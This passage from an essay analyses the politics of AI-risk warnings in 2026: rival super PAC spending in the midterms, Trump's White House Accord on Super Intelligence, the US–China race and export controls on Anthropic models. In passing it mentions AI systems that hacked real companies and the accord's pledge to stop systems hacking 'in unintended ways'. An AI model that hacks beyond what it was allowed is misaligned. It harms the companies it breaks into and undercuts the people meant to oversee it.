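| Prominent backers | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
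| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit connected to Public First, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because money for a group's other work can free its other donors' money for campaigning.

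Bores lost his primary in June. He later blamed the technology industry's money, but the side supporting him outspent the side opposing him by almost two to one, so the result doesn't show that money decided the race. The spending on both sides shows how much the two networks cared about a state legislator who had written one AI law.

Leading the Future's win rate is less impressive than it looks because of the races it entered. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how such groups pad their records by giving to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that by a week before the election, the AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

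Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested about the campaign against Bores.

These sums are small compared with what the tech right gave directly to Republicans. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mostly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and Musk spent about $224 million on Texas alone. Bloomberg puts Musk's total at more than $445 million, about seven times what Public First spent. Musk says that AI could kill everyone, but he funded a party whose president opposes regulating it. Extinction warnings don't seem to have determined where the tech right's money went.

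### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The new members include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice.

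It is unclear how much the warnings influenced voters, who had other reasons to dislike AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centers, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. People also worried about their jobs, and several AI systems had recently hacked real companies. The exit poll didn't separate these reasons from fear of extinction. The swing to the Democrats was also national, so many candidates who campaigned against AI companies might have won without mentioning them.

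HR NEWS noted just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The exit poll doesn't necessarily contradict this, because people asked directly whether AI mattered to them may say yes even if they would have listed prices or immigration first.

### Trump's accord

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed them on "negative forces", according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In September 2026 he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

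On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies voluntarily agreed to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking "in unintended ways". El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* says the agreement does not seem to be legally binding. Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Scott Kupor, formerly of Andreessen's firm. The White House had published nothing by then that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

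The companies benefited greatly from this, because they could say they had accepted outside checks while Trump continued to rule out federal regulation and support the rapid building of data centers. Critics who expected warnings to end in self-regulation were right in this case. But the outcome can't be blamed entirely on the warnings, since Trump, who preferred self-regulation, didn't believe them, and several of the people who issued them had asked for a law.

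On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications where the law allows. Nick Bostrom popularized "superintelligence" as the name of a danger, and Trump now uses it as a brand for American industry. This gives some support to the critics' view that an extinction warning can leave people in awe of AI without making them afraid of it.

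### State power and the race with China

The critics' strongest argument is that talk of AI's dangers feeds national rivalry. A government told that a technology could decide the fate of the world may agree to control it jointly with other governments, but it may also conclude that it has to get the technology first.

Amodei's reply to Sacks in October 2025 combined a defense of safety rules with support for the government's AI ambitions. He praised Trump's plan for AI, said he wanted to maintain America's lead, and mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. He wrote that Anthropic's model Claude was running on classified government networks through partners such as Palantir, which Peter Thiel co-founded. He argued that the real threat to American leadership was the sale of advanced chips to China, not a state safety law.

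Amodei can hold all these views consistently. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous whoever controls it may still think it more dangerous if the Chinese Communist Party does. But extending America's lead gives China a reason to hurry, and hurrying is likely to make it careless. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it.

Trump and Sacks use the rivalry with China to argue against safety rules. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports Trump's view that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and Sacks says China will not accept the limits America imposes on itself. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.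 His first example is weak, because a company can label its output without slowing its research. The second is better, though the nuclear rules didn't stop either side from building thousands of warheads.

People who reject extinction warnings support the AI race just as strongly, so the warnings can't be its main cause. Governments also want AI for ordinary military and economic reasons. In November 2026, members of both parties pushed for tighter limits on chip sales to China for reasons that had little to do with extinction, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

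Warnings of danger may have had a more direct effect on the government's power over individual models. In June 2026 the administration used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's list of announcements. Kahn describes the order as a temporary restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 that led the British government to study the consequences of losing access to American models. Governments use export controls for weapons and other sensitive technology, so a company that describes its model as dangerous makes them easier to justify, although warnings about hacking are a more likely reason for such an order than warnings about extinction.

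That power could be useful if a model were dangerous, but it could also let a president punish a company he disliked or pressure an ally. In 2026, alarm about AI was more likely to strengthen the American government than to lead to a world government, as Thiel fears it will.

### Left-wing politicians who accept the warnings

Bernie Sanders has repeated extinction warnings, so they are not exclusive to the right. He cited Hinton's fear of losing control of AI when he appeared with Naomi Klein, and he has proposed a moratorium on data centers with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Townhall reports that within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Sacks sums up Sanders's position as "shut it all down".

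People can support this moratorium, like those Klein and Taylor propose, to protect jobs, save electricity or limit AI's computing power, without sharing all three aims.

Other Democrats use the executives' warnings against them. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology leaders "build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction". He can accuse the executives of recklessness if they believe their warnings, or of dishonesty if they don't, without predicting extinction himself. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, promised to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

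David Sirota, a former Sanders speechwriter who came up with the story of *Don't Look Up* with its director, is more hesitant. In the film, a comet is heading for Earth and hardly anyone in power will listen to the scientists. In *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira told him that superintelligence was the comet. Sirota agreed that the danger should be "front of mind" and called the Trump administration's efforts to block regulation "insane", but he said he was ultimately not a doomer. He regards concentrated wealth and power as the central problem, and on that view a handful of companies shouldn't control AI whether or not it turns out to be deadly.

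The new Congress may turn some of these concerns into law. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Many extinction warnings depend on this kind of self-improvement. If the bill passes, it will be clear evidence that the warnings have changed the law in a direction the tech right opposes.

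Passing it will be difficult. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Leading the Future's donors lost several of the races they spent the most on in 2026, but they need only 41 senators to block a bill.
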